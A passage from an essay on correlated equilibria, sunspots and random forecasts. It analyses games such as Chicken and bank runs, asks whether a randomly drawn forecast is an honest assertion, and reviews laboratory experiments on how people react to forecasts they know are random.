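The game of Chicken shows how this can make it rational to follow a random recommendation. Suppose that a red car and a blue car reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each driver can wait or go. Aumann uses these payoffs, with Red's first in each pair:

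| | Blue waits | Blue goes |
|---|---|---|
| Red waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Red goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver prefers to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. If they choose independently with the same odds, the only equilibrium is for each to wait two thirds of the time. Each then gets an average payoff of about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

Suppose an electronic sign shows either "Red will go" or "Blue will go", with equal odds, and both drivers know this. When it shows "Blue will go", Red expects Blue to go, so he expects 2 from waiting and 0 from going. Blue expects Red to wait, so she expects 7 from going and 6 from waiting. Neither gains by ignoring the sign, although the draw is unrelated to the bridge, the cars or the drivers' preferences. If both follow the sign, they never crash and average 4.5 each.

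This is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium. In general, a chance device picks an action for each player and tells each one only his or her own part. Let p(j, k) be the probability that it picks j for Red and k for Blue, and let h(j, k) be Red's payoff. Red has no reason to disobey if

Σ p(j, k) [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0

for every suggestion j and every alternative q, where the sum runs over Blue's actions k. The device's odds are a correlated equilibrium if the same is true for Blue.

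The drivers can do better with private messages than with a public sign. Suppose the device picks "both wait", "only Red goes" or "only Blue goes" with equal odds. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting yields 4 on average and going yields 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait. Both therefore obey, and they average 5. If the device showed the whole draw to both drivers, "both wait" would fail, because each driver would expect the other to wait and would therefore go. After a public draw, rational players can settle only on a Nash equilibrium.

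A forecaster who relies on coordination may therefore not need a lottery. The forecast "Blue will go" comes true whenever the sign shows it. The newspaper with self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% for a bank run could choose between them by lot, say so, and still be right each time, because depositors who expect others to panic have good reason to withdraw their money, whatever set off the panic. But the newspaper could have published either figure without drawing lots.

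The drivers could also adopt the opposite convention, in which Blue goes whenever the sign shows "Red will go". Each would follow it for the same reason as before, and every forecast would be false. So rational people can behave like the yes-or-no contrarian even when they know the forecast is random. But they have only reversed the meaning of the words, and anyone who knows the convention can tell from the sign who will go.

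### When there is nothing to coordinate

When one player's gain is the other's loss, a shared signal doesn't help either player. Aumann notes that every correlated equilibrium of such a two-player game is a mixture of pairs of optimal strategies. Holmes and Moriarty each have only one optimal strategy, so a random forecast of Holmes's station can't change the odds either man uses if both are rational and both see it.

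People with partly shared interests can also have nothing to coordinate. Suppose two ice-cream sellers each decide how many boxes to take to the beach, and the price of a box in pounds is 12 minus the total number of boxes. If they can take any amount, including fractions, the only equilibrium is for each to take four boxes and earn £16. Like the drivers, each wants to do less if the other does more. But they can adjust by small amounts, and a random announcement that one of them will bring more gives neither a reason to change. This follows from a theorem in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997), which applies when a single smooth, strictly concave function measures every player's gain from changing their own action, and the players choose from suitable continuous ranges.

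The beach case is much the same. If more people stayed at home after a "yes" than after a "no", the car park would be emptier on "yes" days, and some of those who stayed at home would do better to come. As long as crowding only puts visitors off, turnout must be the same after either answer. Visitors could use the answer to decide who comes, such as odd number plates on "yes" days and even ones on "no" days, but the number who come would not change. Rational visitors who knew about the device would therefore not produce rates of 20% and 70%.

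### Sunspots

Economists have studied the same question in markets. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, call a variable extrinsic if it has no effect on people's preferences, the goods they start with or what they can produce. They nickname such variables "sunspots", after William Stanley Jevons's mistaken theory that solar activity drove the business cycle. In a *sunspot equilibrium*, people correctly anticipate the prices that will follow each value of the sunspot, and some people's consumption depends on that value.

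Cass and Shell prove a result close to the no-news argument. Sunspots can't matter if people dislike risk, agree on the probabilities, and can all trade contracts in advance that pay according to the sunspot. People who dislike risk don't want their income to depend on the sunspot, and they can insure one another completely because the total amount of goods is the same whatever the sunspot turns out to be.

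The result fails if people disagree about the probabilities, because they will then bet on the sunspot and the winners will have more to spend. It can also fail if some people can't trade before the sunspot appears. Cass and Shell consider consumers who are born afterward and so can't insure against it. In their simplest examples, the sunspot then selects one of several equilibria that would exist without it, as the newspaper's draw does. But they also describe an economy that has only one equilibrium without sunspots, yet also has an equilibrium in which sunspots matter. So a random signal can do more than choose among outcomes that were already self-consistent.

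When people agree on the probabilities, there is also always an equilibrium in which they ignore the sunspot. So in theory a random forecast can influence rational people, but it need not. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) reports a laboratory bank-run game in which players responded strongly to random forecasts of withdrawals only when they were very unsure what others would do.

### Rules that depend on the report

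Siebert and Yang (2017), in *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, point out that a credit rating is a sunspot if it contains no information and everyone knows it. Investors have a reason to react to such a rating only if they expect others to. But if a pension fund's rules require it to sell any bond rated below a certain grade, a randomly drawn rating below that grade forces the fund to sell, and the price may fall whatever anyone believes about the borrower.

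The council could arrange something similar by contracting with a bus company to run a free shuttle from a field outside town on every "yes" day. Suppose that, once visitors have taken the shuttle into account, the car park fills on 20% of "yes" days and 70% of "no" days. The council can tell everyone about the device without changing these rates, because visitors still need the notice to know whether the bus is running. Drawing "yes" with a probability of 46.7% again makes forecasts match outcomes on average. But each notice is still usually wrong, and an informed visitor will read "yes" as "there is a bus today, and probably a space".

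### Drawing between neighbouring figures

The no-news argument matters little when the lottery mixes only neighbouring probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that the chance of rain is between 69% and 70%, and tosses a coin to decide which figure to publish. The audience still learns about the chance of rain from the forecaster's choice of these two figures, even though the toss adds no information. Someone who takes the published figure at face value is wrong by at most one percentage point.

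This matters because forecasters need very little randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, imagines a sceptic who bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply, while the forecaster bets against the random number generator that makes his draws. Both start with the same capital. The forecaster can choose his lotteries so that the sceptic's capital never exceeds his own by more than a tiny percentage. If the sceptic grows rich, so does the forecaster, and the fault lies with the generator. The forecasts in each day's lottery can be as close together as the forecaster likes, and for a yes-or-no event he needs at most two. (As in the calibration game, the outcome must be settled before the draw.)

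People bound by a sharp cutoff are an exception. If a law requires the authorities to impose distancing when the forecast reaches 50%, they will act at 50% and not at 49%, even if they know that a coin toss decided which figure was published. Authorities free to use their judgment would have no reason to treat the two figures differently.

Foster and Hart explain why it helps if people can take a forecast at face value. People who have followed a forecaster for years can learn what his figures really mean, but a newly arrived traveller can't. Even experienced users may make mistakes when the forecasts change. Staff at a large online retailer had learned to order more than an old forecasting model predicted they would need. When the company switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the staff adjusted. Visitors who had learned to expect the opposite of the council's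 notices would make the same kind of mistake if the council began to publish accurate ones.

### Is a drawn "yes" an assertion?

If the council posts "yes" without mentioning the device, it may be asserting that the car park will be full. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, distinguishes saying "I predict that she will win" from simply saying "She will win". A speaker can add "but I don't know that she will" to the prediction, but adding it to the plain statement sounds wrong. Cariani concludes that plain statements about the future are usually assertions, and that purely statistical evidence doesn't justify them. For example, before a fair lottery is drawn, you may predict that your ticket won't win, but you shouldn't assert it.

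Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must know a claim to be true before asserting it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists an argument about lottery tickets among the standard arguments for the rule that people should assert only what they know, and adds that many philosophers find these arguments unconvincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes views on which the standard varies with context and justified belief is sometimes enough.

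The council's plain "yes" fails even the weaker standards, because the council knows that the car park will fill on only 20% of the days when it posts "yes". Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, hold that you may predict something only if your evidence makes it more likely than not. Cariani thinks this is too strict, since someone can properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup without thinking Spain has a better than even chance. He requires only that the predicted outcome be more likely than each relevant alternative. With two outcomes, the two rules are the same. Simion argues that even a conjecture requires some warrant, which a coin toss doesn't provide. A guess requires less. Benton and Turri see no contradiction in offering a guess while admitting to no confidence in it, so the council could honestly head its notice "Today's guess".

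The plain "yes" is improper because of the 20%, not because of the randomizing device. The newspaper that draws lots between 10% and 90% can sincerely assert either figure, because its knowledge of the depositors gives it good evidence that the figure will be right once published. The lottery only determines which figure it publishes. But a forecaster who understands the yes-or-no contrarian knows that whichever answer she gives will be false, whether or not she draws it at random.

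If the council adds that a device chose the word, readers can take the notice as a true statement about what the device produced. The notice then doesn't mislead anyone who understands it, but it is no longer a forecast.

### Concealing the lottery

The council's original lottery therefore seems to work only if the council conceals it. There is no shuttle bus and visitors have nothing to coordinate, so rational visitors who know about the lottery will ignore the forecast. Those who don't know will keep reacting to it because they think the council has evidence for it. The council can mislead them without saying anything false about the lottery, by posting "yes" as if it were an ordinary forecast.

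In its defence, the council could point out that both "yes" and "no" are usually wrong. An honest "no" every day would be wrong 70% of the time, and the lottery is wrong about 75% of the time, so the lottery adds little error. But this is a better argument for giving up yes-or-no forecasts than for hiding how the council makes them. If the public's response varies smoothly enough with the published probability, the council could publish an accurate probability instead. A family that turns back after reading "yes" loses a day at the beach, although it would have found a space on four such days out of five.

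Keeping the draw secret until evening is more defensible, because everyone can know the odds and no one is misled. A forecaster in the calibration game can likewise reveal his whole method as long as he hides the day's draw. But a forecast kept secret until evening can't help anyone plan the day.

A forecaster whose public is less contrary could also randomize occasionally and say so. Suppose she announces that she bases nine notices in ten on her best judgment and one in ten on a coin toss, without saying which is which. If the notices based on judgment are right 80% of the time and the random ones half the time, a notice is right 77% of the time overall. Rational readers then have a reason to act on every notice, because they can't tell which ones are random. The forecaster can also compare what follows a random "yes" with what follows a random "no" to measure how people react to each,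 without deceiving them about her method.

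## How people respond to forecasts they know are random

Rational people usually have no reason to act on a forecast they know is random unless they expect others to act on it. Real people might ignore a random forecast that could have helped them coordinate, or follow one that is useless to them. Economists have tested how people respond mainly in laboratory games, where they can produce the forecast with a die or a computer and know it contains no information.

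### Random price forecasts in a market

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) built a market that could settle at either of two prices. The good's value to buyers and its cost to sellers both depended on the median price, so traders who expected a high or low price could bring it about. Some traders did better at the high price and others at the low one. A random public announcement forecast either the high or the low price.

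In Duffy and Fisher's experiment, prices followed the random announcement in every session of a call market, where traders couldn't see each other's bids and offers, but in fewer than half the sessions of a double auction, where they could. Duffy and Fisher conclude that random signals matter when information flows slowly. Traders have less need for a forecast about what others are doing when they can see it for themselves.

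The announcements also had to mean the same thing to everyone and have an obvious connection with prices, which an arbitrary signal lacks. Siebert and Yang describe a 1993 experiment by Marimon, Spear and Sunder in which squares blinked red or yellow on participants' screens. Participants ignored the colours until the researchers ran training rounds that paired each colour with a real change in the market. When the real changes stopped, prices kept fluctuating.

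People who can't talk to one another need some way to settle on a convention, and the ordinary meaning of a word like "high" gives them one. In theory, traders could just as well have treated "high" as a signal for the low price, as the drivers at the one-lane bridge could have reversed the meaning of their sign.

### Random forecasts of a bank run

In Arifovic and Jiang's bank-run game, ten players each had one experimental dollar in a bank and decided whether to withdraw it or wait. The bank paid more than a dollar to each player who withdrew, as long as it had the money, and invested the rest at a higher return for those who waited. Everyone did best if everyone waited. If everyone withdrew, each got only their dollar back. A player who waited while too many others withdrew got nothing.

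All the players saw the same forecast before each decision. In one version of the game, it predicted either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. The instructions said that a computer generated the forecasts at random, that they could be "right or wrong", and that the experimenter knew no better than the players how many people would withdraw. The instructions also said that a forecast was more likely to repeat the previous one than to change.

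In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, waiting paid more than withdrawing only if a large enough share of players waited. They tested three values of this minimum share, running six 50-round sessions for each.

| Waiting pays if more than this share wait | Sessions | Choices that matched a forecast of few withdrawals | Choices that matched a forecast of many withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 98% | 3% |
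| 70% | 4 | 79% to 96% | 78% to 85% |
| 70% | 2 | 29% and 40% | 85% and 88% |
| 90% | 6 | 19% | 89% |

Whatever the forecast, almost everyone waited when only a few others had to wait, and most players withdrew when nearly everyone had to. Between these extremes, players found it hard to guess what the others would do, and the forecasts had a large effect. In four of the six sessions with the 70% requirement, an average of 0.4 to 2.1 players withdrew after a forecast of few withdrawals, and 7.8 to 8.5 after a forecast of many. The bank never ran out of money after a low forecast, but it did in 71% to 86% of rounds with a high one.

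In the other two sessions, players followed the forecasts for the first 20 or 26 rounds. But withdrawals didn't fall far enough during two early runs of low forecasts, so those forecasts failed. The players then stopped responding and kept withdrawing their money.

Every session used the same random sequence of 28 forecasts of many withdrawals and 22 of few. With the 20% requirement, the forecasts of few withdrawals were right and the forecasts of many were almost always wrong, so the forecaster was right in about 44% of rounds. In the four sessions where players followed the forecasts, the same sequence was right most of the time. Someone who saw only that record might have thought the forecaster understood depositors.

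Before the 50 rounds, the players went through six practice rounds in which the researchers had fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. Players who had been told that the forecasts were random had therefore seen six correct ones in a row. This training may have helped the players in the middle version start following the forecasts, but it can't fully explain the result, since players in the other two versions had the same training and soon ignored the forecasts.

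Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, also used training rounds, in a game about employment. Each player ran a firm that was more productive when the other firms hired more workers, and had to predict how many workers the other firms would hire. Players saw a random announcement that either high or low employment was forecast. Under the game's formulas, each firm earns a profit of 8 if all firms settle at high employment and only about 3.1 if all settle at low employment. Players still often followed forecasts of low employment as well as high.

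Some players earned their firm's profits, and others earned money for accurate predictions. Both often followed the announcements, but those paid for accuracy came closer to the employment levels that the theory predicts. This makes sense because a player paid for accuracy loses nothing when everyone correctly expects a slump.

### Following a die at a loss

In *Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Siebert and Yang (2020) used no training rounds and made the randomness clear. Participants watched a video of an experimenter throwing a die and had to type in the number that came up. That number determined whether they saw "the majority will choose strategy A" or "the majority will choose strategy B", and everyone knew the rule.

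The game was a *stag hunt*, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Players stayed in the same groups of three for 40 rounds. A player who chose B always earned €7. A player who chose A earned €12 if the other two also chose A, and otherwise nothing. (Each player received the earnings from one round picked at random, plus €3 for taking part.)

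Some groups saw no forecasts. For a second set of groups, the die was equally likely to give A or B, and for a third it gave B five times in six. Every group that saw forecasts happened to get B in the first round.

| | No forecast | A and B equally likely | B five times in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Players choosing A in the first round | 76% | 37% | 53% |
| Groups that settled on A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
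| Groups that settled on B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Groups that settled on following the forecast | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Groups that didn't settle | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs help explain why a die could have such a large effect in the first round. A player does better on average by choosing A only if the chance that both other players choose A is more than 7/12, or about 58%. If they choose independently, each must choose A with a probability of at least 76%, because 0.76² is about 0.58. Almost exactly that share of players chose A without a forecast, so they were close to the point where A stops being worth the risk. Anyone who thought the forecast might deter a few others had a good reason to choose B.

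The caution was also justified because other players were cautious. In the groups for which A and B were equally likely, 37% of players chose A in the first round, so the chance that two randomly chosen players would both choose A was about 13%. A player who chose A would earn about €1.60 on average, compared with a guaranteed €7 from B.

The forecasts also made it harder for groups to agree. In the first round, all three members made the same choice in three of the seven groups without a forecast, but in none of the 12 groups whose die favoured B. Later, the groups with forecasts took somewhat longer to settle. All three members chose A in about half of the rounds with a forecast of B, compared with 76% of all rounds in the groups without forecasts. These later differences fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

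The evidence on which option groups settled on is weaker still, because there were so few groups. Two groups settled on B when the forecasts were equally likely, and none did without a forecast. But if exactly two of the 14 groups that settled in these treatments would have chosen B regardless, both would have been among the groups with forecasts by chance about 31% of the time. Siebert and Yang also ran one session in which the die had a five-in-six chance of selecting the forecast of A. They saw no effect and left the session out of their analysis.

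In the four groups that learned to follow the forecast, players chose B whenever the die indicated it, so each could expect to earn (5/6) × 7 + (1/6) × 12, or about €7.80 a round. All three could have earned €12 every round by ignoring the forecast. But once a group was following the forecast, no player could gain by being the only one to stop.

Siebert and Yang chose a game in which the better-paid option was also the riskier one. Arifovic and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players coordinated on the best outcome without announcements. Random announcements disrupted this coordination, but no group settled on the worse outcome.

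### How public a random signal has to be

In the games so far, all the players saw the same forecast and knew that the others had seen it. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, tested how much this matters. They paired players, and each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100. If the two numbers differed by d, each player earned 200 − d²/50 euro cents, so a pair earned the most by choosing the same number, whichever it was. A player with no idea what the other would do could limit the risk by choosing 50.

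Before choosing, players in most versions saw a randomly generated 0 or 100. The instructions explained how the computer produced the number, and players had to answer questions to show they understood that it didn't affect their earnings. There were 80 rounds and no training.

In the private versions, the computer secretly picked 0 or 100. It then showed each player that number with 75% or 95% probability, and the other number otherwise. Two players therefore saw the same number 62.5% or 90.5% of the time, respectively.

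| What players saw | Chance that both saw the same number | Average distance of choices from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No number | – | 0.8 |
| Private number | 62.5% | close to 0 |
| Private number | 90.5% | 17.3 |
| Public number | 100% | 46.7 |

When the number was public, every group ended up choosing whatever number appeared. This is a stronger result than in the bank-run game, perhaps because players here had nothing to lose by choosing 0 rather than 100. The signal was also as easy to interpret as possible, since it was one of the numbers players could choose.

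Rational players should ignore a private number, even one that the other player usually shares. Suppose that everyone chooses the number they see, and that two players see the same number 90.5% of the time. A player who sees 100 should then expect the other's choice to average 90.5, so their own best choice is about 90.5. But if everyone does that, the best choice falls to about 83, and repeating the reasoning moves it towards 50. If s is the chance that both players see the same number, each step multiplies the distance from 50 by 2s − 1, which is 0.81 when s is 90.5% and 0.25 when s is 62.5%.

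Two groups nevertheless settled on strategies that depended on a private number when both players usually saw the same one. They lost little by doing so. Against a player who follows the number he sees, the best response earns an average of €1.83 a round, and following one's own number earns €1.81. When the players see the same number only 62.5% of the time, the best response earns €1.53 and following one's own number earns €1.25. Every group in that version learned to choose 50.

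Fehr and colleagues also gave some players both a public and a private number. On average, these players chose numbers 31.6 away from 50, so the public number influenced them less than it influenced players who saw only that number. Changing the private number moved their choices by about nine points, although in equilibrium it should have had no effect. Some groups never coordinated.

A forecaster who publishes one random draw for everyone will therefore influence people more than one who draws separately for each reader. If the separate draws are independent and the two reports are equally likely, s is 50% and the factor 2s − 1 is zero, so a reader learns nothing from his own report about what others saw.

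### Paying to read a random message

Participants can hardly avoid seeing a forecast on their screen, and they may follow it partly because the experimenter put it there. In *Sunspots in Global Games*, Heinemann and Moradi (2018) instead charged their 176 participants to see it.

Players in groups of eight chose between a safe option worth 33 points and a risky one that paid 58 points if enough of the group chose it and 8 if not. The number needed varied between situations. Before choosing, a player could pay one point (about 4.5 euro cents) to read a message that said either "Choose A" (the safe option) or "Choose B" (the risky one). The players knew that each message was equally likely and that everyone who paid would see the same one.

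Players bought the message and followed it in about 10% of decisions, mostly when the number needed was neither very low nor very high. This share fell from about 15% in the first three rounds to about 7.5% in the last three. In roughly a third of the groups, buying and following the message eventually became the most common strategy for some middle range of situations.

In another 2% of decisions, players bought the message and did the opposite, which Heinemann and Moradi suggest was due to confusion or curiosity. If these players were just curious and ignored the message, about as many others would have matched it by accident, and the true share of followers would be nearer 8%. Even if all of them were deliberately defying the message, followers outnumbered them by about five to one.

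Players also guessed how many members of their group would look at the message, and earned more for accurate guesses. On average they expected about twice as many people to follow it as actually did. Some players had only private, imprecise information about how many people the risky option required. Under standard theory, rational players in that position ignore the message even if it is free. But if they wrongly believe that several others will follow it, it can make sense to follow it themselves. A random forecast may therefore influence people who would all ignore it if they knew how few others were following it.

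### When players gain by doing the opposite

In all these games, players gain by doing what others do, or at least by expecting what others expect, so a random forecast can be self-fulfilling. By contrast, drivers on a small road and visitors to a small car park want to avoid one another.

Chicken, the game of the two drivers at the one-lane bridge, is the closest match to this situation in these experiments. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 participants play it with changing partners. The two actions were called X and Y instead of going and waiting. If one player went and the other waited, the first earned 9 points and the second earned 3. If both waited, they earned 7 each, and if both went, they earned nothing. Going therefore earns more on average than waiting only if the other player waits with a probability above 60%.

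In half of the 40 rounds, each player privately received a recommendation to go or wait. The computer drew the pair of recommendations at random, with odds the researchers announced to everyone. The instructions stressed that following the recommendations was optional, and a quiz question checked that players understood this. The researchers compared four sets of odds.

| Recommendations drawn | Average points if both always obey | How often players obeyed | Expected rate if players ignored the advice |
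|---|---|---|---|
| One goes and the other waits | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| As above, or both wait (one third of the time) | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| As above, or both go (one fifth of the time) | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Both wait (four fifths of the time), or only one goes | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The last column assumes that players who ignore the advice go 40% of the time, as in the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium. The players obeyed much more often than that assumption implies in the first two cases, and only slightly more often in the others.

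In the last case, both players would have been better off if both had obeyed, but a player told to wait could gain by going if the other obeyed. The low rate of obedience there suggests that the players weren't just trying to please the experimenter.

The third case is more puzzling because those odds are a correlated equilibrium, so each player does best to obey if the other does. If everyone obeyed, a player told to go would face a waiting opponent 67% of the time. But some players disobeyed, and at the rates of obedience Duffy and Feltovich observed, the figure was just under 60%, so going was no better than waiting.

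When the computer always told one player to go and the other to wait, each could infer what the other had been told, so the advice was equivalent to a public forecast such as "Red will go and Blue will wait". Both players obeyed in 45% of pairs, so that forecast would have been right 45% of the time. Calculated from the individual rates, the share of pairs in which both players did the opposite was about 11%. If the players had ignored the advice, each result would have occurred 24% of the time. Random advice was about four times as likely to be followed by both players as to be disobeyed by both, even though each player wanted to do the opposite of the other.

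Players still had good reason to obey, even though others did not always do so. Going was the better choice if the opponent waited more than 60% of the time. Opponents waited 78% of the time when a player was told to go, but only 43% of the time when a player was told to wait. Yet players told to go went in only 57% of cases, perhaps because they feared a collision that would leave both with nothing.

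People's reluctance to follow recommendations seems to come in large part from doubts about the other player. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that people playing a similar game were reluctant to follow some private recommendations, although they followed about 80% overall. The reluctance disappeared when they played against robots that always obeyed. Players still followed the recommendations when other people received the robots' earnings, which suggests they weren't just more willing to take money from a machine.

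Chicken differs from the beach because neither player wants to make the forecast false, although each wants to do the opposite of the other. Each player also gets their own advice, so one can be advised to go and the other to wait. A public notice that the car park will be full can't specify which visitors should stay at home.

Researchers could test the beach case directly by asking 20 players to choose between staying home for a fixed payment and going to a beach that is worth more than that payment only if fewer than 12 of them go. A die would determine whether everyone saw "the beach will be crowded" or "the beach will be quiet". If players who knew this ignored the forecast, about the same number would go after either one. If more went after "quiet" than after "crowded", the random forecasts would be making themselves less likely to come true.

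Existing experiments give some reason to expect such a reaction at first. Players deciding whether to go to the beach would have no obviously best choice, and random forecasts have had their strongest effects when players were unsure what others would do. The effect lasted in the bank-run game, but here it would probably fade, because players who noticed that the beach was emptier after a forecast of "crowded" would start to go.

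### Predictions of coin tosses

People may also follow random forecasts when nobody's choice affects anyone else. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) asked people to bet on five tosses of a fair coin and offered to sell them predictions. The predictions couldn't affect the tosses, and the players gained nothing by betting the same way as others.

The New Statesman reported that most participants in the experiment ignored the predictions. But after a short run of correct predictions, many were willing to pay for the next one, even though they understood that the tosses were random. Those who did well in a test of statistics and numerical skill were just as likely to pay.

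Following a prediction is harmless here, since heads and tails are equally good bets and the player has to choose one, but paying for the prediction is a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that people can come to value a forecast they have every reason to think worthless, but not that they would give up something important to follow it.

Lucky runs are also common. Three predictions of a fair coin will all be right one time in eight, so about ten out of 80 people will see this happen at the start. Such runs are rarer when forecasts are self-defeating. The town council's random notices were right on only about 25% of days, and at that rate three in a row would all be right less than 2% of the time. In the bank-run game, by contrast, enough players eventually followed the random forecasts to make a run of them come true.
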